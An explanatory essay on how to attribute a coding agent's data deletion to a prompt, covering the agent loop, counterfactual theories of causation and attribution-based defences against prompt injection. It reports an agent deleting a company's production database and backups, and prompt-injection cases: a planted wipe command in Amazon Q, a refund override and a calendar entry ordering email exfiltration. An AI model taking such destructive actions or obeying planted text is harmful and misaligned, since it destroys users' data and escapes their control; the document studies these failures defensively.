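# Attributing an AI coding agent's destructive action to a specific prompt

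## How a coding agent comes to delete data

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by repeatedly issuing commands through tools, with little or no human action between steps. Those commands act on real files and services, and some do lasting damage. In April 2026, a single call from such an agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, according to its founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. After such a loss, someone usually opens the trace (the ordered record of the run), finds an instruction shortly before the deletion, and infers that the instruction caused it.

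Attributing a deletion to a prompt leaves out other things that had to happen. The model had to turn the prompt into one command out of many possible ones, other programs had to execute that command, and the data had to be where the command could reach it. Any of these could have gone differently with the same prompt.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness is the program around the model that assembles its input, runs its commands and returns the results. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses the word in this sense for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and OpenAI's Codex has the same design. One cycle of Codex, as Bolin explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), runs roughly like this:

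1. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text that the model receives when it chooses its next action.
2. The model computes probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the system draws one at random. This drawing, called sampling, repeats until the reply is complete. The reply is either a message to the user or a tool call, meaning a command or request for the harness to execute.
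3. The harness executes the tool call.
4. The harness adds the call and its result to the context, and the model runs again on the longer text.

The loop stops when the model replies without a tool call.

Anthropic's *Agent loop*, a guide for developers, describes a small case. A developer asks for a fix to the failing tests in one file. The model calls for a test run, and three tests fail. It then reads the source file and the test file, edits the source, runs the tests again, and ends with a message that all three pass. The harness executes five tool calls in response to the developer's one-sentence request. Bolin notes that longer jobs can run to hundreds of calls before control returns to the user.

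Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, puts the loop into symbols. At step k the model receives the context s_k. Its action a_k is a random draw from the probabilities that the model assigns to possible actions, given that context:

a_k ~ π(· | s_k)

The symbol π stands for the model, which chooses each action. The tool then returns a result, o_k. After the run, a score y between 0 and 1 records the outcome. For a deletion, the simplest score is 1 if the data are gone and 0 if they remain. Shah calls the text s_k the state, but "context" is a safer word because the agent's machine also has a state. That environment state consists of the files, links, credentials, permissions and running services present when a tool call executes.

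After each step, the agent's latest action and its result are normally added to the end of its context. In Codex, for example, each input is an exact prefix of the next. The context therefore includes both a sentence the developer typed an hour ago and an error message that arrived a second ago, and either can affect the next action. An instruction's appearance shortly before the deletion is weak evidence that it caused the deletion, because much other text came before the deletion too.

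For the same reason, an agent may decide on a harmful action at an earlier step than the one that carries it out. In Shah's example, a customer-support agent receives a message ordering it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the purchase, decides on the refund, issues it and writes a confirmation. Shah argues that blaming the call that issued the refund is a category error, because the call only carried out a decision from the step before. A coding agent can likewise write "empty each build folder" into a plan early on and run the matching command many steps later.

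The context can't grow indefinitely, because a model can take in only so much text at once. When the context gets too long, the harness replaces earlier parts with a summary, a process called compaction. Anthropic warns in *How Claude Code works* that the summary may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation. An instruction such as "never touch the data directory" can therefore appear in the trace but be missing from the context the model had when it deleted the data.

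### Texts that can act as prompts

Engineers use the word "prompt" in two senses. For Bolin it is the entire input to the model. In the narrower sense, which is the one at issue when people blame a prompt, it is a piece of instructing text within the context. Without further qualification it means the message that the user typed, but that message is only one of the texts that can play this part:

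- The system prompt comes from the makers of the agent or the model. Codex carries its own instructions for each model, and OpenAI's server adds a system message whose content the harness does not control.
- Project rules are standing instructions that a team keeps in a file with its code, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code. The harness supplies them again with every request, so they outlast compaction.
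- The user message is what the developer types.
- Stored memory consists of notes that the agent saved in earlier sessions. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its memory file, whichever limit comes first, at the start of each session.
- Tool output is whatever a command returns. Much of it is plain data, but an error message that advises the reader to clear the build directory is an instruction in all but name.
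- Planted text is an instruction that somebody has put into material the agent will read, so that the agent acts on it. The technique is known as prompt injection, and the refund message is an example.

The harness also inserts its own text during a session. Anthropic's documentation mentions a user who finds that the agent has followed a rule they never wrote, such as adding a co-author line to a commit (a saved set of code changes). The rule may have come from a reminder that Claude Code added to the conversation.

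Labels in the trace do not always distinguish these texts. Each item in a Codex input has a role, which in decreasing order of priority is system, developer, user or assistant. Codex gives the role "user" to the developer's typed message, to standing instructions it gathers from several sources, and to its own description of the working directory. *Agent loop* explains that Anthropic's developer kit also returns the results of tool calls as user messages. An investigator who sees "user" beside an instruction therefore still has to find out who wrote it.

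### Where the candidate causes enter

The four main possible causes of an agent deleting data are the prompt, randomness in the model's choice, the behaviour of the tools, and the state of the environment. Each enters the agent's loop at a specific point.

A prompt is part of the context s_k, and it can affect the files only by changing the probabilities of the actions the model might take.

Randomness enters when the system draws a_k, so two runs with exactly the same context can produce different commands, one harmless and one destructive. Shah points out that the output of models on shared servers varies even at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove randomness from sampling. Once drawn, an action stays in every later context as fixed text, so an early chance result can affect the rest of the run.

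The model outputs a command as text, and other programs determine what that command does. The first is the harness, which may run the command at once, ask the user for approval, or block it. If the command is blocked, the model receives a rejection message as its result and typically tries something else. If the command runs, its effect depends on the rules of the shell (the program that interprets typed commands) and of any utility the shell starts.

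What a command does also depends on the state of the environment, because the same command does different things on different machines. By default, an agent can have broad access. Anthropic says that Claude Code can run any command that its user could run from the same terminal. Whatever the agent reads about the machine, such as a list of files or a warning about disk space, also becomes part of the context and can influence later actions as a prompt would.

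### An invented example

In an invented example, a developer tells a coding agent, "The disk is full, clean up the old build folders so the tests can run." The project's `builds/` directory holds two ordinary build folders, `v1` and `v2`, and a symbolic link called `data`. A symbolic link is a small file that contains the path of another file or directory. This one points to `/srv/customers`, which holds the live customer data.

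Two commands are plausible at this point, and both use `rm`, the standard Unix utility for deleting files. The `-r` option deletes directories and everything in them, and `-f` deletes without asking for confirmation.

| | `rm -rf builds/*` | `rm -rf builds/*/*` |
|---|---|---|
| Paths that `rm` receives | `builds/data`, `builds/v1`, `builds/v2` | `builds/data/accounts`, `builds/data/orders`, `builds/v1/app`, `builds/v2/app` |
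| What it deletes | The link and both build folders | The customer data and the contents of both build folders |
| What remains | The customer data, and an empty `builds/` | Two empty build folders, and a link to an emptied directory |

In this run the agent chose the second command, and the customer data were gone.

Before `rm` starts, the shell replaces a pattern containing an asterisk with the list of paths that match it, so `rm` receives only the list. According to *glob(7)* in the Linux man-pages, a reference manual for Linux, this expansion treats each level of a path separately, and an asterisk never matches a slash. So `builds/*` matches the entries of `builds/`, while `builds/*/*` matches the entries one level further down.

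The first command's list of items to delete includes the link itself. The Open Group's (2024) standard for Unix-like systems requires `rm` to remove the link rather than its target, and not to follow links into other parts of the file system as it descends through directories. The data therefore stay where they were. A program that used the link would fail until someone restored it, but no customer records would be lost.

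In the second command, the link is part of the path to the item being deleted. The operating system resolves a path such as `builds/data/accounts` from left to right. The Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)* explains that when a component before the last one is a link to a directory, the system continues from the directory it points to. Here, `accounts` is therefore an ordinary directory inside `/srv/customers`, and `rm` deletes it like any other.

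Both rules appear in the Linux man-pages' *symlink(7)*. `rm` "never follows a symbolic link", but commands always follow links in the earlier part of a path. These rules are consistent because the first applies only to the object being deleted. A developer who remembered only that rule would judge `rm -rf builds/*/*` safe.

The second command is not unusual either. It deletes the contents of the build folders but keeps the folders, which suits any script that expects them to exist. On a machine without the link, the two commands would free nearly the same amount of space, and most people would not care which one ran.

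All four candidates contributed to the loss in this invented example. The developer asked for a deletion, but only of *old* build folders, and neither command distinguishes old folders from new ones. The two commands are identical up to their last two characters, and the same context could have led to either. The shell and `rm` followed their rules, and no confirmation was required. Somebody had placed a link to live data among the build folders, and the agent had permission to delete that data. The candidates are also not independent, since the developer made the request because of a full disk, which is part of the environment.

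Little of this is visible afterwards. `rm` prints nothing when it succeeds unless an option makes it list its deletions, so the result o_k would have been empty after either command. In the trace, the developer finds a request to clean up, then `rm -rf builds/*/*`, then an empty result. Does that record show that the developer's prompt caused the loss?

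## What it means for one prompt to cause one deletion

The record establishes an order of events. People usually get from that order to a cause by an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. The prompt came before the deletion.
2. Without the prompt, the agent would not have deleted the data.
3. Nothing else explains the difference.
4. So the prompt caused the deletion.

A trace can support premise 1, but it cannot settle premise 2 or 3, because premise 2 is about a run that never took place and premise 3 compares that run with the real one.

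### What the premises need

Premise 1 requires that the prompt came before the command and was still in the context when the model chose it. Compaction may have removed the prompt by then. Even if both conditions hold, it is still a large step to conclude that the prompt caused the deletion. The philosopher David Hume made the same kind of step in a single sentence in 1748, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) points out. He defined a cause as an object that objects of another kind regularly follow, and then, "in other words", made the different claim that without the first object the second would never have existed.

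Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished transcript isn't enough to tell a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. Their example comes from ActBench, a collection of 24,000 agent runs with planted instructions. The instruction arrived in a response from a service, rather than in a source such as a local file, in 84.9% of the successful attacks, but also in 84.6% of all the tasks they could label. After adjustment, the odds ratio for this route was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data don't show an effect in either direction. Likewise, if most sessions on a crowded machine begin with a request to clean up, most deletions will follow such a request even if the requests don't cause them.

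Premise 2 needs a rule about what stays the same in the imagined run. David Lewis, whose 1973 theory is the best-known account of causation in terms of what would have happened otherwise, keeps the past as it was until just before the supposed cause. In the invented example, the imagined run therefore starts with the same full disk and the same link in `builds/`, and differs only from the developer's message onwards. Lewis's rule excludes backward reasoning, such as arguing that if the developer had not asked for a cleanup, the disk must have had room, so the agent would have deleted nothing.

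Premise 3 requires the two runs to match in everything except the message, including chance. Suppose someone reruns the invented incident with a more careful message and the data survive. That result alone is almost no evidence that the original message caused the loss. The original message leads to a loss in only 6% of runs, so the data would probably have survived a rerun with that message too.

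The premise also rules out other explanations only for the *difference* between the two runs. A factor present in both, such as the link, can still be a cause of the loss, so the conclusion can only be that the prompt was *a* cause. Singling out one cause as *the* cause is a further step that depends on what the speaker cares about.

### The but-for test and where it fails

Premise 2 applies the but-for test, which courts use and most modern definitions of causation start from. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives the test's standard form, in which one event caused another if the second would not have occurred without the first. Lewis took a similar approach because he thought of a cause as "something that makes a difference".

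In the invented example, the link passes the test because without it, `rm -rf builds/*/*` would have emptied only two build folders. The agent's permission to delete the customer data also passes. The developer's message passes too, but this is unhelpful because there would have been no run without a message. By that standard, the first message of a session, whether careful or careless, is a cause of everything the agent goes on to do, including the tests it fixes.

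The but-for test also rules out some real causes. Suppose, in a variation on the invented example, that the project rules say, "If the disk is full before a test run, empty every build folder," and that either this rule or the developer's message alone would reliably lead the agent to run `rm -rf builds/*/*`. The developer asks for a cleanup, and the agent runs the command, which frees enough space that the rule never applies. Had the developer asked only for a test run, the agent would have found the disk full, followed the rule and destroyed the same data. The message therefore fails the but-for test, even though the agent ran the command in response to it.

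Philosophers call this pre-emption. In the standard case, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. The bottle would have broken without her throw, because Billy's aim was just as good, yet almost everyone says Suzy broke it.

In overdetermination, neither factor preempts the other. If the invented rule were instead "Empty every build folder before a test run", with no condition about the disk, the rule and the message would both call for the deletion when the model chose its command, and either would be enough. The data would still be lost if only one were removed, so neither passes the test, although removing both would have saved the data.

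It is harder to tell pre-emption from overdetermination with prompts than with rocks. An observer can see whose rock hits the bottle, but when two instructions are in the same context, the model produces one command from the whole text, and the trace contains no separate event for each instruction. A closer parallel may be Lewis's case in which a major and a sergeant shout "Advance!" at the same moment and the soldiers advance. Soldiers obey the senior officer, so the major's order is the cause. Lewis's evidence was that a different order from the major would have changed what the soldiers did, while a different order from the sergeant would not. An investigator could similarly make slight changes to the system prompt and the user message, one at a time, and see which ones change the command. As a definition of causation, though, this test counts too many things as causes. Under it, December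 rain that delayed a forest fire from January to February would be a cause of the fire, though few people would say so. A sentence that only made the agent delete the data a minute later would likewise be a cause of the deletion.

### The prompt rather than what?

Pre-emption and overdetermination require a better test, but the trivial result about the opening message arises because asking what would have happened "without the prompt" doesn't specify what replaces it.

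Schaffer, in *Causal Contextualism*, discusses a railway switch with three settings. One sends the train down a broken track to disaster, one sends it slowly to the station along the local track, and one sends it there quickly along the express track. Someone chooses the local track and the passengers arrive. That choice caused them to arrive if the alternative was the broken track. If the alternative was the express track, they would have arrived anyway, and the choice only caused them to arrive slowly. Schaffer concludes that a causal claim needs a contrast for the cause and another for the effect, so that it says this rather than that caused one outcome rather than another.

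The developer in the invented example asked the agent to "clean up the old build folders". To ask whether that broad wording made the difference, we can compare it with a narrower message that makes the same request, such as "The disk is full, delete `builds/v1` and `builds/v2` so the tests can run." The effect also has to be stated as a contrast. The agent would have deleted something with either message, so the broad wording did not cause a deletion rather than no deletion, but it may have caused the loss of the customer data rather than only the build folders.

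Philosophers disagree about whether contrasts belong to the meaning of "cause". Lewis held that every factor on which the outcome depends is equally a cause, and that which ones are worth mentioning depends on the conversation. An investigator doesn't have to take a side, because once someone has stated both contrasts, the answer doesn't depend on who is asking.

An investigator can use a principle from law to choose the contrast. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, write that legal responsibility requires the *wrongful aspect* of a person's conduct to have caused the injury. By analogy, if the complaint against a prompt is that it was vague, the contrast should remove only the vagueness.

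The test is too easy to pass if any replacement prompt counts. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding the step at which an agent's run went wrong. A language model proposes several minimal corrections to a step, the method re-executes what follows, and the step scores 1 if at least one correction turns failure into success. This is a sensible way to search for repairs, but it would be a weak test of whether a prompt is to blame, because adding "and delete nothing outside `v1` and `v2`" might prevent the deletion in many runs where the original prompt was ordinary. If the agent's behavior varies between runs, trying more replacements also makes it more likely that one succeeds by luck.

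### Actual causation

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed the most influential repair of the but-for test for pre-emption and overdetermination. They describe a situation by variables and by equations that give the value of each variable in terms of others. Changing a variable means overriding its equation and working out the consequences. In Halpern's 2015 version, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

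- X = x and the outcome both happened.
- There is another value x′ for X, and a set W of other variables (possibly empty), such that the outcome would not have happened if X had been x′ while everything in W kept its actual value.
- X contains nothing superfluous: no smaller part of it meets the other conditions.

With W empty, the second condition is the but-for test, so every but-for cause remains a cause. Unlike the but-for test, the condition also lets us hold some facts fixed as they actually were. For Suzy and Billy, we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. Given that, the bottle would have stayed whole if Suzy had not thrown.

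The invented variation with the conditional rule has the same structure. Let M be 1 if the developer's message asks for a cleanup, and R be 1 if the rule is in the project file. Let A be 1 if the agent runs the command because of the message, B be 1 if it runs the command because of the rule, and L be 1 if the data are lost:

A = M

B = R and not A

L = A or B

In the actual run, M, R, A and L are 1 and B is 0. Setting M to 0 makes A equal 0, which makes B equal 1, and the data are still lost. But if B is held at its actual value of 0, setting M to 0 makes L equal 0, so the message is an actual cause. The rule is not an actual cause, because the agent still acts on the message when R is set to 0, and the data are lost whichever other variables are held at their actual values.

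With the unconditional rule, the model reduces to L = M or R. Changing M or R alone does not save the data, whichever other variables are held at their actual values, but changing both does. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, the message and the rule are therefore a cause together, and each is *part* of a cause. The 2001 and 2005 versions allowed some variables to take values they never had, so under those versions each instruction is a cause by itself. Halpern claims only that his definition is useful, not that he has proved it right, and he remarks that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes under it.

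The drawback is that the answer depends on the causal model. Halpern and Pearl state in *Causes and Explanations* that a causal claim holds only relative to a particular set of variables and equations. If an investigator leaves out A and B, the conditional rule looks exactly like the unconditional one. To include them, the investigator has to know that the agent would have consulted the rule only on finding the disk full, and a trace of the actual run doesn't contain that information. The definition also requires only *some* other value x′, which could be "no message at all", so the investigator still has to choose the contrast.

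### A necessary element of a sufficient set

Lawyers faced the same difficulties and developed a different test. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* traces the idea from H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, and the philosopher J. L. Mackie, to a 1985 article by the legal scholar Richard Wright. Wright defined a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set, or NESS. An investigator lists actual conditions that were together enough for the outcome, then asks whether they would still have been enough without the factor in question. The factor only has to be necessary to that set, so it can be a cause even if another set could also have produced the outcome.

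Wright's test makes overdetermination easy to handle. In the invented variation with the unconditional rule, the message, the link and the agent's permissions are together enough for the loss, but the link and permissions alone are not. The same is true with the rule in place of the message, so the message and the rule are each a cause. In the variation with the conditional rule, the set containing the rule must also include a full disk at the start of the test run. The agent had already freed the space, so that set was never complete, and only the message is a cause. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) gives conditions under which a version of Wright's test is equivalent to the Halpern-Pearl definition used at the time, and reports that these conditions hold in all the examples he and Pearl had considered.

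In the original invented example, which includes chance, the message, the link and the permissions were not sufficient for the loss, because the data survive 94% of runs in which all three are present. Adding the command `rm -rf builds/*/*` makes the set sufficient but the message unnecessary, because the command would do the damage whatever led to it. The set needs something that comes before the command, which is the random numbers used in sampling. With those in the set instead of the command, the message is necessary if the same numbers would have produced a harmless command under the narrower wording.

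The Halpern-Pearl account leaves the same fact unknown. It treats the random numbers as a background condition in the causal model, so whether the prompt caused the deletion in this run depends on what the same random numbers would have led to with other words in the context. Neither definition provides that fact and the trace doesn't contain it, but statistics can give some indication of how likely each outcome was.

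### From a rate to a single case

General causal claims, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", are easy to confuse with claims about one case, such as "David's smoking caused David's cancer". For prompts, the general claim is that messages like this one raise the deletion rate, meaning the share of repeated runs from the same starting point that end in the loss of the data. The single-case claim is that this message caused this loss.

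Repeated runs bear directly on the general claim. In the invented example, an investigator restores the starting point 400 times, gives the agent the original message in half the runs and the narrower message in the other half, and counts the losses:

| Message | Runs | Losses | Deletion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 200 | 12 | 6% |
| Narrower wording | 200 | 2 | 1% |

If these rates are accurate, the original wording makes a loss six times as likely, but the rates are uncertain because there were so few losses. They also don't show whether the original wording caused this particular loss, since some runs end in a loss under the narrower wording too, and this run might have been one of them.

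The probability of necessity is the quantity that applies to a single case. Tian and Pearl, in *Probabilities of Causation* (2000), define it as the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the supposed cause, given that both occurred. Here it is the probability that the customer data would have survived under the narrower wording, given that the developer used the original wording and the data were lost.

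No experiment of this kind measures it directly, because each run has only one message. The two rates nevertheless limit what it can be. Write p1 for the deletion rate with the original wording and p0 for the rate with the contrast. If the choice of wording is independent of everything else that affects the outcome, Tian and Pearl prove that the probability of necessity (PN) satisfies

max(0, (p1 − p0) / p1) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − p0) / p1)

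With the invented rates, the lower bound is (0.06 − 0.01) / 0.06, or 0.83. The formula for the upper bound gives 0.99 / 0.06, or 16.5, which is capped at 1.

To see where the limits come from, imagine knowing how each of 200 runs would end under both wordings. Twelve must end in a loss under the original and two under the narrower one. Many combinations fit those totals, and these are the two extremes:

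| How the run would end | Greatest overlap | No overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Loss under both wordings | 2 | 0 |
| Loss under the original only | 10 | 12 |
| Loss under the narrower only | 0 | 2 |
| No loss under either | 188 | 186 |
| Original-wording losses that the narrower wording would have avoided | 10 of 12 (0.83) | 12 of 12 (1) |

The two columns have the same rates, so no number of further runs of this kind would show which is closer to the truth.

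The lower bound is exact if the supposed cause never prevents the outcome, an assumption that Tian and Pearl call monotonicity and epidemiologists call "no prevention". In the table, this means that no run falls in the row "loss under the narrower only". The assumption may be reasonable for a drug or a poison, but it is doubtful for a prompt, because a vague request might sometimes lead the agent to list the directory and notice the link, where a precise one would have led it to act at once. If the original wording does sometimes prevent a loss, the probability of necessity is higher than 0.83.

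Independence of the wording matters more. It holds in the experiment because the investigator chooses the message, but it fails in ordinary logs. Developers ask for cleanups when disks are full, and full disks may be most common on old machines with forgotten links. Comparing logged sessions with and without a cleanup request would mix the effect of the request with the effect of the machine.

Tian and Pearl use an invented lawsuit over a drug to show how misleading a rate from the wrong population can be. In an experiment, 16 in 1,000 patients given the drug die, against 14 in 1,000 of the others. From these rates, the formula above gives a lower bound of only 0.125 on the probability of necessity. But the man who died had chosen to take the drug, and among people who choose for themselves, 2 in 1,000 of those who take it die, against 28 in 1,000 of those who don't. A more general formula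 combines both sets of figures, and in this contrived case it puts the probability of necessity at exactly 1. Terminally ill patients had avoided the drug, so everyone who took it and died would otherwise have lived. For a coding agent, the runs should likewise start from the state in which the incident happened, because rates from a standard set of test projects may not apply to that state.

The bounds are narrow in the invented example because the two loss rates differ widely. If the narrower wording had led to losses in 5% of runs instead of 1%, the lower bound would drop to 0.17 while the upper bound stayed at 1, and we would learn almost nothing about the single case from the experiment. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) derives tighter bounds for studies that also measure other characteristics of each case.

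### Whether raising the chance is causing

All of this assumes that each run has a definite answer to how it would have ended under the other wording. Tian and Pearl say that their probabilities express ignorance about fixed background conditions, and that this assumption breaks down where chance is intrinsic, as in quantum mechanics. The assumption is hard to apply to a coding agent. Software usually gets its random numbers from a deterministic generator, so in principle one can ask what the same numbers would have produced with different words. But the new words change the probabilities to which the numbers apply, and after the first token that differs, the later numbers are used to make different choices. The answer may therefore depend more on how random numbers happen to be matched to tokens than on the prompt.

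Lewis offered an account that doesn't need such answers. Suppose a bomb is wired to a Geiger counter, with a dial that sets how likely it is to explode within ten minutes. Someone turns the dial up from a low setting and the bomb goes off. It might have gone off anyway, so turning the dial fails the but-for test, yet it clearly seems to be a cause. Lewis proposed that one event depends causally on another if, without the other, its chance would have been *much less*. On this view, the invented message caused the loss, because the narrower wording would have cut the chance from 6% to 1%. The proposal suits language models well because a prompt affects a model's output only by changing how likely each output is.

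The Stanford Encyclopedia has examples that illustrate two objections to the view that causing an outcome means raising its chance. The first is that raising the chance is not enough. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it. Billy's throw also raised the chance that the bottle would break, but he did not break it. The second is that raising the chance isn't necessary. A surgeon who operates to reduce a patient's very high risk of a heart attack may cause one by operating.

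Both can happen with an agent. A vague request may raise the deletion rate, while the loss itself comes from a faulty test script that the agent would have run anyway. Or a developer adds, "Look inside each folder before deleting anything." This instruction lowers the deletion rate overall, but in one run the agent follows the link to look inside, mistakes the contents for old build files and deletes them.

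Lewis could answer the surgery case by finding an intermediate event that the operation made more likely and that in turn made the heart attack more likely. He never solved the case of Billy's throw. Northcott (2009), in *Natural-born determinists*, defends probability-raising accounts of causation against both objections, partly by appealing to how people think about causes. Other philosophers have tried to extend the Halpern-Pearl approach to situations involving chance, but there is no agreed solution.

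For the invented incident, the two views nearly agree. On Lewis's view, the wording was a cause of all twelve losses, provided that each resulted from the agent's response to the request. On the but-for view, it was a cause of ten, eleven or twelve of them, and nobody can say which. The trace helps check the condition on Lewis's view, because it shows whether the command that deleted the data came from the cleanup or from something unrelated, such as a test script. If the rates were 6% and 5%, the two views would diverge, and neither would give much support to the claim that the prompt caused the loss, because the chance would not have been *much* lower under the other wording and as many as ten of the twelve losses might have happened anyway.

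## Measuring how much a prompt influenced the action

The deletion rates in the invented example come from hundreds of complete runs. Investigators can instead examine a single step, which takes less compute. They take the context in which the model chose the destructive command, change one piece of text, and compare the command's probability before and after the change. This only makes sense if the text was in the original context, and text found during an investigation may never have reached the model.

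### Whether the text reached the model

In July 2025, an intruder planted a prompt in Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant. 404 Media reported at the time that the prompt told the agent to wipe the user's files and cloud resources. *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, explains how the prompt got in. The build settings for the extension, which adds the assistant to a code editor, contained an access token with excessive permissions. The intruder used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public source code, and the release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

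The code was meant to pass the prompt to the agent by calling Amazon Q's command-line program. AWS says a syntax error kept the code from executing and that it changed nothing in any customer's environment. According to *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), the code does execute when the extension starts, but the syntax error makes its call to the command-line program fail. This version fits press reports that the code had run without doing harm. In both versions, the planted prompt never reached a model. Amazon revoked the token, removed the code and released version 1.85.0.

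Suppose a user of version 1.84.0 had lost files that week through an ordinary mistake by the agent. Anyone searching the machine would have found, inside the agent's own software, text ordering it to delete files. That text would have looked like conclusive evidence even though it had nothing to do with the loss. To rule out this error, an investigator needs the exact request that the harness sent to the model at the step in question. If a text is missing from that request, it could have influenced the command only through something it caused earlier in the run.

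### Leave-one-out attribution

If the prompt was in the context, the simplest measure of its influence is leave-one-out attribution. The investigator deletes the prompt, leaves everything else alone, and calculates how much less probable the recorded action becomes. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, write the score as

Δ = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C \ X)

Here C is the context, X is the piece of text, Y is the action, and C \ X is the context without X. A positive score means the text made the action more probable, and a negative score means less probable. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.69 means the text doubled the probability.

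A program can compute these numbers without rerunning the agent by feeding the recorded command to the model and multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to the command's tokens. This takes one pass through the model for each version of the context. The company running the model has to make those probabilities available, but most commercial services don't do so for text that the user supplies.

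Kim and colleagues use the score to catch prompt injection while an agent is working. When the agent proposes a risky action, such as sending a message or writing a file, their system CausalArmor scores the user's request and each tool result in the context. In ordinary work, the request has the highest score. After a successful injection, the request's score for the harmful action is often close to zero, while one tool result's score rises sharply. By default, CausalArmor intervenes whenever a tool result outscores the request. A language model strips the instructions from that result, CausalArmor blanks out the reasoning that the agent wrote after reading it, and the agent chooses an action again.

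Attacks succeeded against CausalArmor 0.29% of the time, averaged over the models and attacks tested. In a harder test, another language model adapted its attack as the conversation progressed. Those attacks succeeded 89% of the time against an undefended agent and 3.7% of the time against CausalArmor.

Kim and colleagues calculated these scores with a smaller open model, Gemma-3-12B-IT, rather than the agent's own model. They cited earlier work in which leave-one-out scores had a correlation of 0.94 between models that differed tenfold in size. This may be good enough for an alarm, which only has to rank a planted instruction above the user's request. It is weaker evidence in a dispute over one incident, because the score describes how a different model would have responded to the text.

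The method did much worse, even as an alarm, when another group tested it. In *AgentSentry*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran CausalArmor with three other models, and about 12% of attacks succeeded. CausalArmor also intervened in 45% to 66% of harmless tasks, so in many of them a tool result must have outscored the request although nobody had planted an attack. Zhang and colleagues were promoting a rival system, so their results call for caution, but a gap this wide suggests that the ranking depends heavily on the model and the setup.

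### Replacing the wording

Deleting the developer's message from the invented example would produce a very large but uninformative score, repeating the trivial result of the but-for test. If the probability of `rm -rf builds/*/*` fell from 6% to, say, one in a million, the score would be ln 60,000, or about 11.

The formula works equally well with a replacement instead of a gap, and the replacement can be whatever contrast the investigator has chosen. In the invented example this is the narrower message, which names `v1` and `v2`. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the agent loses the data exactly when it issues `rm -rf builds/*/*` at this step. The invented deletion rates are then also the probabilities of the command, and the score is

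ln 0.06 − ln 0.01 = ln 6 ≈ 1.8

The lower bound on the probability of necessity was (p1 − p0) / p1, which equals 1 − p0/p1. Since the score Δ is the logarithm of p1/p0, the bound is also 1 − e^(−Δ). A score of 1.8 gives a bound of 0.83, as before.

A score of 1.8 means the loss is about six times as likely with the wording as without it, whether the rates are 6% and 1%, 60% and 10%, or 0.6% and 0.1%. This ratio is the relevant quantity when a loss has already happened and someone wants to know whether the wording caused it. A team deciding whether to ban the wording needs the difference between the rates, because a ban would prevent fifty losses per hundred runs if the rates are 60% and 10%, but only one per two hundred runs if they are 0.6% and 0.1%.

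CausalArmor divides each score by the number of tokens in the action, so that long tool calls don't get large scores just because they are long. This is sensible for comparing texts, but the resulting score can't be converted into a probability of necessity. If the command in the example has twelve tokens, 1.8 becomes 0.15, for which the formula gives a meaningless 0.14.

### The user's request or something the agent read

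The dispute is often over whether the agent acted on the user's request or on something it read in a tool result. Deleting the tool results is a poor way to decide this, because agents legitimately depend on them. For example, an agent asked to email whoever is on call will send no email without the rota, because it needs the rota to find the address.

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, therefore try to take the orders out of tool results and leave the facts in. They define the "control effect" of the tool results on a call as the same difference of logarithms, except that the second context contains tool results that still inform the agent but no longer steer it. Nobody can construct that context exactly, and most services don't reveal the probabilities anyway. Their system, AttriGuard, approximates the comparison like this:

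1. The agent proposes a tool call, and AttriGuard holds it back.
2. A language model rewrites the tool results. It turns code-like structures into sentences and commands into reports, so that "You should send the report" becomes a statement that, according to the text, the report should be sent.
3. The agent's model chooses again from the rewritten results. The user's request and the agent's own earlier actions stay exactly as they were, so that small differences in planning can't accumulate.
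4. If the same call appears again, AttriGuard lets it run. If the tool is the same but the details differ, another language model judges whether the call still fits the request. If the tool doesn't appear at all, AttriGuard blocks the call.

He and colleagues tested four models on 882 attacks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. They report that no standard attack succeeded. They then gave an automated attacker access to the defence's decisions and up to 200 attempts to refine its text. The attacker succeeded in 6.6% of 61 cases with one model and 9.8% with another.

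The false alarms matter more for attribution. With Llama 3.3 70B, the share of harmless travel tasks that the agent completed fell by roughly 20%. He and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's instability on long tasks, which made its calls vary between the original and the replay, so that AttriGuard wrongly counted the variation as influence from the tool results. The verdict also depends on how thorough the rewriting is. In a test with another model, AttriGuard flattened code-like structures but left commands as commands, and 12% of attacks got through.

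AgentSentry, the system that Zhang and colleagues built, varies the user's request as well. After a tool result arrives, it replays the agent's next choice under up to four conditions without executing anything. In one of their examples, a user asked an agent to schedule a lunch. The description of a calendar event contained a planted instruction to read the user's unread email, forward its contents to the attacker and delete the sent message. The replays for two of the agent's proposed actions came out as follows:

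| User's request | Tool results | Creates the lunch event? | Reads the unread email? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | Yes | Yes |
| Replaced by an audit question | Kept | No | No |
| Kept | Planted instruction removed | Yes | No |
| Replaced by an audit question | Planted instruction removed | No | No |

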